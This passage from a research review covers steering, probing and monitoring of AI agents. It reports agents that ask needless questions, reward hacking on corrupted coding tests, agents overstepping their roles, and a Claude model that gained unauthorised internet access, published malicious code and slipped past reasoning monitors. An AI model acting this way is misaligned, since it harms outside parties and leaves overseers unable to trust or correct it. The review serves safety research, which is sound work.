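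The researchers then steered the model with a probe taken from the point where it starts to name the page element, which corrected 85% of the invented actions but turned 7% of the valid ones into invented ones. At those rates, the share of invented actions would fall from 32.6% to about 10%. A corrected action exists on the page but may still not help with the task.

It is unclear why steering worked so much better here than in the grid experiments. One possible reason is that Aghzal and colleagues trained their probe to predict the model's behaviour, not the correct answer. Such a probe is more likely to detect activations that affect what the model does.

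Even so, the probe did not reveal how the failure arises. Aghzal and colleagues strengthened attention heads and weakened other components that seemed to be involved, but their best combination corrected only 8.9% of the invented actions. The model also relied on different parts of the prompt at different steps. In half of the valid steps, it had already used the same element, and it could recover the name from its history when the researchers corrupted the list.

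The original prompts gave the available actions in JSON, a structured data format. When the researchers presented the same actions as a numbered list, the probe became much less accurate and steering lost much of its effect. The steering direction evidently depended on how the prompt formatted the actions as well as on whether the model was about to invent an action.

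## Is editing inside the model better than prompting or retraining it?

To edit a model internally, developers need access to its activations and labelled examples of the failure, and they have to search for the right layer. They could instead add a sentence to the prompt or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the behaviour they want. Researchers rarely compare all three approaches. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) notes that studies of steering mostly compare one steering method with another or with prompts, and seldom with fine-tuning.

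*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) makes one of the most direct comparisons on agents, using an easily recognised failure.

### An agent that asks too often

The agent gets a one-line task, such as "Ship the Sam draft now", and a list of three items. It must either act on one item or ask a question. Each scenario is paired with another that has the same instruction but different items, so that the request is clear in one and ambiguous in the other. If only one draft is addressed to Sam, asking which one to ship wastes the user's time.

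A fixed rule stands in for a human overseer. It is given the item the request refers to, and when the agent makes a mistake, it steps in with the right reply. An independent annotator who judged 60 episodes agreed closely with the rule (a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The method has not yet been tested on a log of real human corrections.

The researchers could study only models that sometimes asked needless questions about clear requests and sometimes acted on them directly, because a probe needs examples of both. Five of thirteen model families qualified. Of the other eight, three always asked, two almost never did, and three could not follow the reply format. Four of the five qualifying models asked needless questions on 84% to 90% of clear requests, and Microsoft's Phi-4 did so on 36%.

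### Turning a question into an action

Zavattari and colleagues trained a probe to predict, from the activations at the last token of the prompt, whether the model was about to ask. They then used the probe's weights as a direction and changed only the activations' position along it. For example, if this position averaged 2 when the model asked and 6 when it acted, they would set it to 10, which is above the acting average by the difference between the two averages.

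This turned 72% to 100% of needless questions into actions, depending on the family. When Qwen wrote out its full replies, it acted on the right item 95% of the time. Gemma acted on the right item in all 65 replies that switched to an action.

Random directions changed at most one decision in 74, but the researchers tested them only with a milder edit, which stops at the acting average (6 in the example). With that edit, the learned direction changed 12% to 20% of decisions in four families and 75% in Phi-4. The learned direction still clearly outperforms random ones, but by much less than it appears from the headline figures.

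The best layer also varied, from 55% to 81% of the way through the network, so developers would have to find it again for each model.

### A clear request and a question anyway

A second probe estimated whether the request was ambiguous. In four families, its reading was firmly on the "clear" side and nearly the same whether the model asked needlessly or acted. These models seem to represent that the request is clear and ask anyway, so training them to recognise ambiguity better would probably not help. Phi-4's readings were much closer to the boundary when it asked needlessly, which suggests that it was uncertain.

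Zavattari and colleagues also pushed Qwen's and Gemma's activations along this second probe's direction, which hardly changed the models' decisions. They conclude that the decision does not depend on the model's belief about ambiguity. But the probe may have found a copy of the information that the model doesn't use, the problem that Luo and colleagues designed Natural Value Transport to avoid. The model could therefore have another, less accurate estimate of ambiguity that does affect its decision.

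### What supervision costs

The researchers judged each remedy by how much work it saved an overseer with limited attention. They define the burden as

*B* = (*W* + 2*I*) / *N*

where *N* is the number of episodes, *W* is how many the overseer watches, and *I* is how often it has to step in. Failures in unwatched episodes cost nothing.

The simulated overseer watches each episode with probability 1 − *t*, where *t* is its trust in the agent. Trust starts at 0.5, drops to 0 whenever the overseer steps in, and rises by 0.1 after each watched episode without a mistake, up to 0.95.

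In one run with Phi-4, the overseer watched 61 of 200 episodes and stepped in 10 times. Each intervention counts twice, so the burden was (61 + 20) / 200 = 0.405. After an edit to the model's weights, the overseer watched 48 episodes and stepped in 5 times, for a burden of (48 + 10) / 200 = 0.29. The burden fell by 28%, but total failures, watched and unwatched, fell by 64%, from 28 to 10. Most of the burden came from watching, which declines slowly because trust takes time to recover.

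### Steering against an instruction

Zavattari and colleagues then combined the two probes into a gate, steering the model only when one probe classified the request as clear and the other predicted a question. In three runs of 200 new scenarios with Qwen, this cut the burden by 73%, 91% and 87%. These reductions depend heavily on which episodes the overseer watches, so the total number of failures is a more reliable measure. It fell from 91 to 24, from 86 to 17, and from 95 to 16.

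The side effects were small but not trivial. The agent asked two to four fewer legitimate questions out of about 93 and acted on a few more ambiguous requests. The burden measure gives acting on an ambiguous request the same weight as asking a needless question, although shipping the wrong draft is usually worse than asking about the right one.

For comparison, the researchers added "do not ask unnecessary questions" to the prompt. This *increased* the burden by 20%, 1% and 11%.

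That result is weak evidence about prompting in general, because it comes from one short instruction given to a 3-billion-parameter model. The instruction was also always present, whereas the steering was applied only when the probes triggered it. A fairer comparison would send the agent a message only at those moments, telling it that the request is clear.

Text prompts can work well when they arrive at the right time. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) used a second language model to watch an agent search for information and correct it in writing when it lost track of its goal. Without special training, the second model improved the agent's results on seven question-answering benchmarks by 1.84 points. After reinforcement learning, it improved them by 6.66 points with fewer than one correction per task.

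A result on Gemma also suggests that the gate mattered more than the exact direction. Zavattari and colleagues made another steering vector by comparing the model's activations when it was told to always ask and when it was told to never ask. With the same gate, this vector cut the burden by 89%, compared with 63% for the probe's direction.

### Writing the correction into the weights

Steering requires the probes and the edit to run whenever the agent does, so the researchers tried to make the correction permanent by training. The weight steering in Sokoban, by contrast, only multiplied existing weights by a constant.

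They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices. The training data combined the overseer's corrections with the model's own replies from successful episodes. In one version, which I'll call localized training, they trained only the layers around the point where steering had worked. In the other, plain imitation training, they trained every layer on the same data.

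To pass, a trained model had to meet four criteria set in advance. The overseer could step in no more than half as often, and its burden had to fall by at least 50%. The agent could lose no more than 10 of about 100 legitimate questions, and its score on a short test of general ability could drop by no more than five points.

| Model | Localized training: runs passed | Imitation training: runs passed | Main reason for failures |
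|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Imitation lost 11 to 14 legitimate questions |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | Localized training produced an agent that never asked |
| OLMo-3, 7 billion | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Localized training lost 12 to 15 legitimate questions |
| Mistral-Nemo, 12 billion | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Localized training lost 51 to 92 legitimate questions |
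| Phi-4, 14 billion | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Localized training cut the burden too little |

Localized training passed in 4 of 13 runs and imitation training passed in 9, so imitation is the better default. Phi-4 was unstable only under localized training.

Qwen is the exception, but its imitation runs exceeded the limit on lost questions by only one to four. More seriously, imitation training also taught Qwen to repeat questions the user had already answered, which it did in 9 to 15 of 100 episodes. Localized training avoided this, and it passed again when the researchers repeated it from two new random starts, although one run was exactly at the limit for lost questions.

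Both kinds of training reduced the overseer's burden more than steering did, though steering is easier to switch off. On the same Qwen scenarios, the burden was 0.205 after imitation training, 0.225 after localized training and 0.385 with gated steering.

### Two failed predictions

After testing Qwen and Gemma, the researchers wrote down a rule predicting that localized training would pass if the probe's direction had low overlap with the direction from the "always ask" and "never ask" instructions, and fail if the overlap was high. They measured overlap by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The rule was based on the low overlap in Qwen (0.12) and the high overlap in Gemma (0.52).

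OLMo-3 had the lowest overlap (0.07), but localized training failed and imitation passed, the opposite of the prediction. OLMo-3's decisive layer was about halfway through the network, compared with about 80% of the way through in Qwen and Gemma, so the researchers revised the rule to be based on depth.

Both rules correctly predicted that localized training would fail on Mistral-Nemo. For Phi-4, the overlap rule predicted a pass, while the depth rule predicted that the agent would lose too many legitimate questions. In the first run, the agent lost only nine but reduced the burden by just 28%, so both rules were wrong. The researchers stopped there instead of fitting a third rule to the same five models.

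Later runs on Phi-4 complicate this verdict. In the second run, the agent lost 11 legitimate questions, as the depth rule had predicted. The third run passed every criterion, as the overlap rule had predicted. If the runs had come in a different order, the researchers might have kept one of the rules. Even so, all three runs on OLMo-3 contradicted the overlap rule.

An experiment on Gemma offers a partial explanation for why localized training fails. The model could not learn the corrections with only three trainable layers. With 8 to 12, it learned never to ask for clarification. It needed 18 of its 26 layers to learn to act on clear requests and keep asking about ambiguous ones. Learning when to apply a correction apparently takes more capacity than learning the correction itself. But Qwen learned both with 8 of its 36 layers, for reasons that are still unknown.

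### Checking the software first

Zavattari and colleagues had planned to study a different failure. In 45% to 67% of episodes across three models, the agent asked a legitimate question, received an answer and then asked again.

The cause was the scaffold, the software that runs the agent and assembles its prompts. It showed the agent the user's answer but not the agent's own question. When the researchers included the question, the failure disappeared in both models they tested. Editing the weights could have hidden this bug and might have stopped the agent from asking a second question when it needed to.

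Imitation training later produced the same behaviour in Qwen even though the scaffold now included the question. The failure can therefore come from either the scaffold or the weights. Testing the scaffold first takes little effort and can rule out a cause that probing the model would not fix.

### Cheating on impossible tests

A well-written prompt did much better against reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in how its work is measured. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) ran the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on programming tasks with corrupted tests, which it could pass only by cheating, for example by writing in special answers. They also ran it on the original tasks with correct tests to check that their remedies did not damage its skill.

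The researchers compared written principles against cheating with several steering vectors. They made one vector from the difference between the model's activations when it planned to cheat and when it declined to. They trained others directly to make honest statements more likely and cheating statements less likely.

Some versions add the vector at every token of the model's reasoning. Others use *activation capping*, which changes the activations *h* only when their position along a direction *v* exceeds a threshold τ:

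*h*′ = *h* − max(0, *v*·*h* − τ) *v*

With a threshold of 3, the formula moves a position of 5 back to 3 and leaves a position of 2 unchanged. The table shows the prompt and some of the 20 steering settings.

| Remedy | Cheated | Submitted honest work | Solved original tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Written principles in the prompt | 2% | 78% | 77% |
| Difference vector, capped | 0% | 75% | 72% |
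| Trained vector, added | 0% | 92% | 82% |
| Trained vector, capped | 2% | 75% | 63% |

Each figure comes from only 60 runs, so the difference between 2% and 0% is a single run. The best vector also looks better partly because it was selected from many settings. The prompt prevented cheating about as well as the vector did and required no access to the model's activations.

Meek and colleagues argue that steering should be more robust than prompting, because a user can contradict a prompt. When they added a sentence telling the model to ignore any rule that stopped it from passing the tests, the prompt lost most of its benefit. But they did not test steering against the same sentence, so they have not shown that it would do better.

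They also tested steering on requests outside programming. Without steering, the model cheated on 42% of them. The most effective vector reduced this to 6%, but the share of degenerate answers rose from 4% to 11%. A gentler vector reduced cheating only to 28%, but degenerate answers fell to 1%. They had to choose new steering strengths for these requests, and they had trained the most effective vector with different example sentences. The test did not include the written principles, so we can't tell from it whether steering transfers better than a prompt.

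### When training has rewarded the cheating

Prompts may be less effective when a model has learned to cheat despite them. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026), the prompt describes the flaws in a programming test and forbids the model from exploiting them. Reinforcement learning still rewards successful exploits, and GPT-OSS-20B learns to use them.

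Ustaomeroglu and Qu recorded the activations of the earlier, honest version of the model as it read invented examples of cheating, and built a monitor from them. They then steered the later version whenever the monitor's score was high. On 64 problems, cheating fell from 37.5% to zero. The model kept all 12 of its honest solutions and added two more, but it left more problems unanswered.

They also used the internal signal to improve retraining, by repeating the reinforcement learning with a penalty for responses that the monitor flagged. Cheating stayed near zero in three runs, even after twice the original amount of training, and the models solved more new problems honestly than models trained without the penalty. A simple linear probe worked about as well as their more elaborate monitor.

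Developers can also combine prompting with training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested "inoculation prompting", which adds a sentence to the prompt during training and removes it afterwards. Two Qwen models cheated nearly 100% of the time with the sentence present and almost never without it, apparently because the training had tied the cheating to the sentence.

### Agent teams and tool calls

Steering did better than other remedies when language-model agents in a team overstepped their roles. For example, a code reviewer may rewrite the program instead of commenting on it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Own Role*, tried to prevent this in ChatDev, a system of agents that write software together. Their method adds a steering vector for the agent's role, with a strength that depends on a probe's estimate of the probability that the agent is overstepping. The table gives results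 with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

| Remedy | Tasks with overstepping | Software quality (0 to 1) | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.67% | 0.755 | 341 s |
| Examples in the prompt | 25.92% | 0.813 | 294 s |
| A judge that orders rewrites | 15.25% | 0.811 | 461 s |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 11.50% | 0.830 | 228 s |
| Steering scaled by a probe | 7.75% | 0.838 | 211 s |

Fine-tuning performed almost as well as steering, but it needed nearly nine times as much computation to prepare for each role. Steering at a constant strength reduced overstepping further, to 5.92%, but lowered quality to 0.821 and occasionally produced meaningless text.

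The same trade-off appears when an agent has to decide whether to use a tool. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in *ASA* that often failed to call a tool when it needed one. Fine-tuning raised its F1 score from 0.18 to 0.57, while steering raised it to 0.50. But the fine-tuned model also called a tool in 46% of cases where none was needed, compared with 5% for the steered model. Without a probe to control when steering was applied, the steered model's rate rose to 50%. Even with the probe, steering reduced the accuracy of the tool names in the model's calls from 96% to 74%.

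### Where prompts have the advantage

The researchers who compared these methods on agents were developing internal methods themselves, so they had more reason to refine those than the alternatives. A broader benchmark favours prompting, although it tests written style rather than agents' behaviour. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) scored prompts and steering vectors from 0 to 4 on how well they produced a requested trait without harming the rest of the answer. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, a simple prompt scored 3.10 and the best steering method 2.56.

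The gap between steering and prompting was wider for more specific requests. For a broad trait, such as expressing independence, the best steering method scored about 3, close to the prompts. For a specific one, such as using the word "self-authored", it scored below 2, while prompts still scored about 3.

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) suggests that one reason is that a prompt affects some tokens more than others, a pattern common steering methods do not reproduce. Adjusting the steering strength for each token made steering competitive with prompting on some tests, but prompting remained better for complex instructions, which a single steering vector could not represent. A single vector is therefore likely to be at a disadvantage in getting an agent to follow a detailed plan, which resembles a complex instruction. Stopping an agent from asking a needless question is simpler because it requires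 only one choice between two kinds of reply.

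## Can overseers read internal plans to foresee what an agent will do?

An overseer could use an agent's plan as a warning, without trying to change the agent's behaviour through steering, prompting or retraining. If the agent settles on a course of action some time before carrying it out, a monitor that reads the plan could raise an alarm while someone can still step in. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that is going to run a red light to save time.

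### What a useful warning requires

A warning based on an agent's plan has to come early, which usually makes it less accurate. In Sokoban, the agent makes some of its worst mistakes in the first few steps, when its plan is still forming and a monitor would see only part of it. Later in a level, though, a probe can read a box's direction fifty steps ahead.

The monitor also has to work in situations unlike those it learned from. Developers have few real examples of harmful plans, so they would probably have to train it on staged ones. Even small differences can matter a great deal. The probe that Aghzal and colleagues used on web agents became much less accurate when they presented the same list of actions in another format.

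Finally, the decoded plan must match what the agent then does. Sandmann and colleagues' chess network often finds a winning sacrifice in its middle layers and then plays something safer, so a monitor reading those layers would predict the wrong move. A monitor can predict an action without finding the activations that cause it, as long as it reads something that reliably accompanies them. But a correlation that holds in every test may fail in a new situation, and researchers have less reason to expect such a failure if they know how the plan produces the action.

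### Predicting the next five moves

Chung and colleagues compared four agents trained on Sokoban. Two plan explicitly: MuZero, which has built-in search, and Thinker, which also has a world model but learns how to use it. The other two were a DRC and IMPALA, a standard model-free agent included to represent agents that don't plan.

The researchers trained each agent for 25 million steps and then recorded it playing. They used up to 50,000 steps of this play to train a separate network, the predictor, to forecast the agent's next five actions. In the baseline version, the predictor received only the current board and the action the agent was about to take. In the other version, it also received something from inside the agent:

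- for MuZero, the simulated line of play that its search visited most
- for Thinker, all its simulated lines
- for the DRC, its hidden state at every tick
- for IMPALA, the output of its last convolutional layer

A forecast counted as correct only if all five actions were right. With the full training data, the predictor forecast MuZero's actions correctly 40% of the time from the board alone and 87% of the time with the plan. If mistakes on the five actions were independent, that would mean about 83% and 97% accuracy per action. Thinker's plans helped by a similar amount. Forecasts based on MuZero's plan can still be wrong because MuZero searches again before every move and may choose different actions.

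The DRC's hidden state and IMPALA's activations each improved the forecasts only moderately. IMPALA supposedly has no plan to read, so its improvement makes the DRC result hard to interpret. Activations may help simply because they describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from than the picture. Chung and colleagues left this question to later interpretability research.

Chung then worked with Bush on the study that found the arrows in a DRC and used them to redirect the agent. That study is much better evidence that the DRC's activations contain a plan. The 2024 comparison may also understate how predictable a DRC can be. Bush and colleagues trained theirs for ten times as long, and they used probes for specific facts about each square, whereas the 2024 predictor had to learn which parts of the hidden state were useful.

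### Running the agent in a simulator

An overseer can also predict an agent's actions by running a copy of it in a simulator, without reading its activations. Chung and colleagues trained one world model alongside the DRC and another alongside IMPALA. They ran each agent in its world model for five steps and gave the result to the predictor. The predictions for these two agents were even more accurate than those made from MuZero's and Thinker's plans, because the world models reproduced Sokoban almost perfectly.

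Real environments are harder to reproduce, so the researchers made accurate modelling difficult by shrinking the world model, replacing a random quarter of the agent's actions with doing nothing, or displaying the agent up to one square from its true position. Predictions based on simulation generally lost more accuracy than those based on MuZero's and Thinker's plans. An agent may follow a plan even if the forecast behind it is wrong, so the plan can still reveal the next action. In a poor simulator, the copy of the agent may encounter positions unlike any in its training and behave in ways the real agent would not.

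Reading plans should therefore work better than simulation in places that are hard to simulate, such as busy roads. But this experiment compared the plans of explicit planners with simulations of the other two agents, so it doesn't show that a DRC's activations would stay as predictive as MuZero's plan did.

### Harm that is not part of the plan

Overseers usually care more about the effects of an agent's actions than about the actions themselves. To test whether such effects can be predicted, Chung and colleagues painted a random empty square blue, which had no effect on the game, and trained predictors to forecast whether the agent would stand on it within five steps.

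The plans of MuZero and Thinker greatly improved these forecasts, but the activations of the DRC and IMPALA did not help. The researchers suggest that these last two agents ignore the blue square because it doesn't affect their reward. MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly, using world models that had learned to reproduce the whole picture, so their simulated positions included the blue square.

This is a serious problem for oversight, because many harms are side effects that the agent has no reason to represent. A delivery robot's plan might include every turn of a route across a flowerbed without representing the flowerbed. To foresee the damage, the monitor would have to combine the route with its own map. The DRC's predictor could see the blue square on the board, so it could have done this, but it evidently didn't learn to from 50,000 steps. It should be easier with a plan that people can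 read, such as the arrows that Bush and colleagues found, which an overseer could use to check whether the agent's route crosses the square.

### What an agent writes and what it leaves out

Unlike a Sokoban network, many language-model agents write out their reasoning before they act. A person or another model can read this text without special tools, and it can describe a long plan in detail, including the systems the agent means to use. Activations have been much less informative so far. Arghal and colleagues could rarely decode even five correct moves from GPT-OSS-20B's activations before it reasoned.

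But written reasoning can be incomplete. Hanna and Ameisen give this as a reason to study unwritten plans, which could let a model scheme without alerting the monitors that read its text. METR, a group that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, raised a similar concern in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It said Claude Opus 4 could in theory do some misaligned reasoning "instinctually", in a way evaluations would not make obvious.

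The unwritten plans that researchers have traced in language models are short, usually a single word or a rhyme. Carrying out hundreds of coordinated actions without writing down any of the plan would probably be much harder for an agent. That is some reassurance for overseers who rely on written reasoning, though the evidence comes from models much weaker than today's best.

Activations might reveal what the text omits, but the tools for reading them in large models have faults. Anthropic mainly uses two. A natural language autoencoder turns activations into a paragraph of explanation, which may describe things that aren't in the activations. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word, so it produces only a score for each word. Anthropic treats agreement between the two tools as meaningful evidence. It still trusts a model's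 written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions more, because researchers have more experience interpreting both.

### A plan in plain view

Anthropic used all these sources of evidence to investigate three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It has made only a preliminary assessment of a fourth, which it discovered later. The company was most concerned about the incident involving Claude Mythos 5. The model's task was to hack a fictional company, and a configuration error gave it internet access even though the prompt stated that it had none.

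Within its first 70 actions, the model decided to put a package containing malicious code on PyPI, a public site that supplies most Python software. It spent most of the session trying to register an account, and published the package after about 1,400 actions. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's live database.

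An overseer would have had plenty of warning, since the model settled on the upload more than 1,300 actions before completing it. But its written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated, which made the plan look harmless. New monitors that Anthropic later tested, which review a model's reasoning after the fact, missed the incident because they concluded from the reasoning that no real harm was occurring. Other safeguards would have stopped it, including the classifiers that screen Anthropic's released model Claude Fable 5 for cyberattacks, but the incident occurred in tests run without such protections.

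The model could recognise evidence that the internet was real. When separate copies of it saw each result from the session in isolation, they judged 79% of the results to be from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly identified incoming evidence as real following only about 1 in 100 actions. Anthropic's interpretability tools "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or overstated its confidence. This is evidence of a gap between the text and the activations, but it isn't enough for an overseer to tell what the model believed.

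Even a perfect reading of that belief might not have predicted what the model would do. Anthropic restarted it from the point where it was about to commit to the upload and added signs that the internet was real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from 11%, but it still took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, the same as before. Telling it unambiguously that the server was on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it. For most of the session, the model's plan therefore predicted its behaviour better than its doubts did.

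After tests in which models took 19 actions to try to hack outside parties, Britain's AI Security Institute could not yet say when the models understood that their actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

Simulation doesn't fully solve this problem for language models, because they may recognise that the situation is simulated. In Anthropic's replica of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time, but only after stating that their environment was simulated. They were right, so it is unclear what they would have done on the real internet.

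The timing of the overseer's response also matters. When Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of runs if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since then. The effect of an early reminder may wear off, so an early warning is most useful if it lets the overseer block the harmful step itself.

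### Evidence from inside the largest models

Developers now report some evidence from inside their models in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a section on large-scale monitoring of activations during reinforcement learning. *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of these methods, describes a sparse autoencoder, which breaks one layer's activations into features, much as a transcoder does for a block of neurons. Researchers gave the features labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

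An overseer could use a feature of this kind to choose which transcripts to examine first. But the feature reveals a theme rather than a plan, so an overseer who sees that "avoiding suspicion" is active still doesn't know what the model will do. The feature might also activate on a story about somebody else avoiding suspicion.

Anthropic also searches a model's activations for signs that the model has detected a test but hasn't written this down. Yalvaçer explains in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that the company's researchers then suppress those signs and check whether the model behaves differently.

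Digital Applied (2026), summarising the June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, reports that the model was aware of being graded in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments with a high risk of cheating the grader. The model almost never mentioned this awareness, so it was visible only with interpretability tools. It changed how the model presented its work, for example by leading it to add caveats, but not the code itself. In real use, the figure fell to about 3%.

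This is a good example of activations revealing something that the written reasoning left out, but what they revealed was the model's representation of its situation. None of these findings involves reading a sequence of future actions from a model of this size, which would be a much stronger result.

### Why METR considered the risk low

Internal evidence would be most valuable if it could help show that a model is safe to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a safety case about misalignment, arguing in part that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that its alignment assessment indicates severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the company raised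 its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low after the cybersecurity incidents.

METR's October review of the argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. The reviewers gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

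Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it made no redactions. Their reasoning still suggests that nobody can yet rely on internal monitoring to show that these models are safe. Limited capability is also only a temporary reason for confidence, since models are becoming more capable.

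### Most alarms would be false

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if harmful plans are rare. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an agent has a harmful plan at one step in 10,000. The monitor detects 95% of these plans and raises a false alarm at 1% of harmless steps. Over a million steps, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
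| Harmful plan | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No harmful plan | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or 0.94%. In general, if *p* is the share of steps with a harmful plan, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

For half its alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the monitor could raise a false alarm on only about one in 10,500 harmless steps. False alarms are a much smaller problem when failures are common. Aghzal and colleagues' web agent chose an unavailable action in 32.6% of steps, and at that rate about 98% of the original monitor's alarms would be real. Good results on frequent mistakes are therefore weak evidence that a monitor could cope with rare and dangerous plans.

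Monitoring can flag more transcripts than people can read. In Anthropic's search for further incidents, a first scan of roughly 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. These incidents involved seven test runs, or about one for every 1.3 million flagged transcripts. This ratio is not a false-alarm rate, because the first scan looked for internet access rather than harm. A live monitor would also have to sort through its alarms before the agent acted.

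An overseer could reduce false alarms by using two monitors, one for activations and one for written reasoning, and responding only when both raise an alarm. If each had the rates in the example and their errors were independent, about 47% of these joint alarms would be real, and the pair would still detect 90% of harmful plans. In practice, their errors might not be independent, because the same unusual but harmless task could trigger both. Requiring agreement would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitors that read its reasoning flagged nothing. Responding to either monitor would avoid that problem but nearly double the false alarms.

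The error rates may also change over time, since a model trained against a monitor may learn to evade it.

The harm from a false alarm depends on the response to it. Chung and colleagues warn that an overseer might shut down an agent that was not going to do anything unsafe. With the rates in the example, this would happen about once every hundred steps, making the agent useless for long tasks. Briefly pausing the agent while another system checks its next action would be much less disruptive, provided that the check doesn't simply rely on the agent's own account of what it is doing.

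## Can the approach work on agents much larger than a Sokoban network?

The most complete account of an agent's plan comes from a Sokoban network with 1.29 million parameters. GPT-OSS-20B, the language model used in several of the agent studies, has about 15,000 times as many. A bigger obstacle than size may be that the Sokoban research also depended on several convenient features of the game and the network, most of which large agents lack.

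### What made Sokoban tractable

Perhaps the most useful feature of the Sokoban network was that its activations line up with the board, so researchers knew where to look for the plan for each square. Some channels were slightly out of line, but these were easy to correct. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) tried shifting the board by up to two squares in each direction and kept whichever of the 25 shifts best predicted a channel's activations. A language model has no such layout. It computes a set of activations for each token, and any of them may carry information about the whole text.

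Sokoban's rules are also local and deterministic, so a three-by-three kernel is big enough to encode a push, and a person can recognise the push in the weights. By contrast, a website's response to a click depends on code that the agent never sees.

Sokoban has only four actions, so each move has just three alternatives and edits are easy to test. On ordinary levels, a solver can also find a good solution for comparison. A web agent writes its actions as text, the valid actions change from page to page, and often nobody knows which is best. In the WebShop experiments, for instance, researchers had to estimate the value of each click.

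People could inspect all 96 channels in the Sokoban network, but the Qwen-3 transcoders have about 1,700 times as many features in a single layer. Even in Sokoban, 21 channels remained unlabelled after inspection, and they may still matter to the plan. When Taufeeque and colleagues predicted activations from the board and the upcoming moves, the average correlation was 40% for the unlabelled channels, compared with 48% for the combined path channels, which they count as part of the plan.

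Finally, the researchers chose in advance which plan format to look for. They looked for directions attached to squares, which was a good guess because a Sokoban solution consists almost entirely of these. An agent that repairs software might represent its plan as a list of steps, a description of the finished program, or only the next thing to check. A probe finds only the format it was trained to find, so the agent might have a plan even if the probe found nothing.

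| Condition | Sokoban network | Chess network | Language model on a text grid | Web agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations line up with places | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Local, deterministic rules | Yes | Deterministic, but pieces move far and an opponent replies | Yes | No |
| Known best action | On ordinary levels | In puzzles | Yes | Rarely |
| Small, fixed set of actions | Four | No | Four | No |
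| Few enough parts to inspect by hand | Yes | No | No | No |
| Obvious format for a plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The two middle columns give a rough idea of which conditions matter most. Arghal and colleagues kept nearly all the task's conveniences but changed the network, and their decoder rarely got even five future moves right. Jenner and colleagues studied a chess network, which plays a much more complicated game but has separate activations for each square. They could read where the follow-up move would go, and could change the network's choice by altering the activations at that square.

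This suggests that activations tied to places help more than simple rules do. However, the comparison is confounded because a language model can write its plan down, so it may have less need to hold one in its activations, and because Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that required looking ahead.

### Failures that develop over many steps

In the 2026 position paper *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues argue that the usual tools are poorly suited to the failures that matter most in agents. They distinguish surface-level failures from trajectory-level ones. In a surface-level failure, for example, an agent looking for attractions in Hong Kong picks the right link but leaves out a closing bracket. In a trajectory-level failure, an agent asked for Cristiano Ronaldo's World Cup statistics from espn.com searches Google and clicks through to Wikipedia.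 Each action is well formed, but the agent chose the wrong course.

The paper identifies three assumptions behind existing methods. One is *localizability*, which means that a few components and input positions are responsible for a behaviour. This is reasonable for sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", where researchers can change "keys" to "key" and trace the effect on the verb. But an agent's decision may depend on the task, the page and everything the agent has done so far.

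*Stationarity* is the assumption that researchers can compare similar inputs. Activation patching needs closely matched inputs, but every action changes the page and lengthens the agent's history. A failure may also appear long after the step that caused it. Aghzal and colleagues note that a coding agent's early misdiagnosis can carry over into the whole repair.

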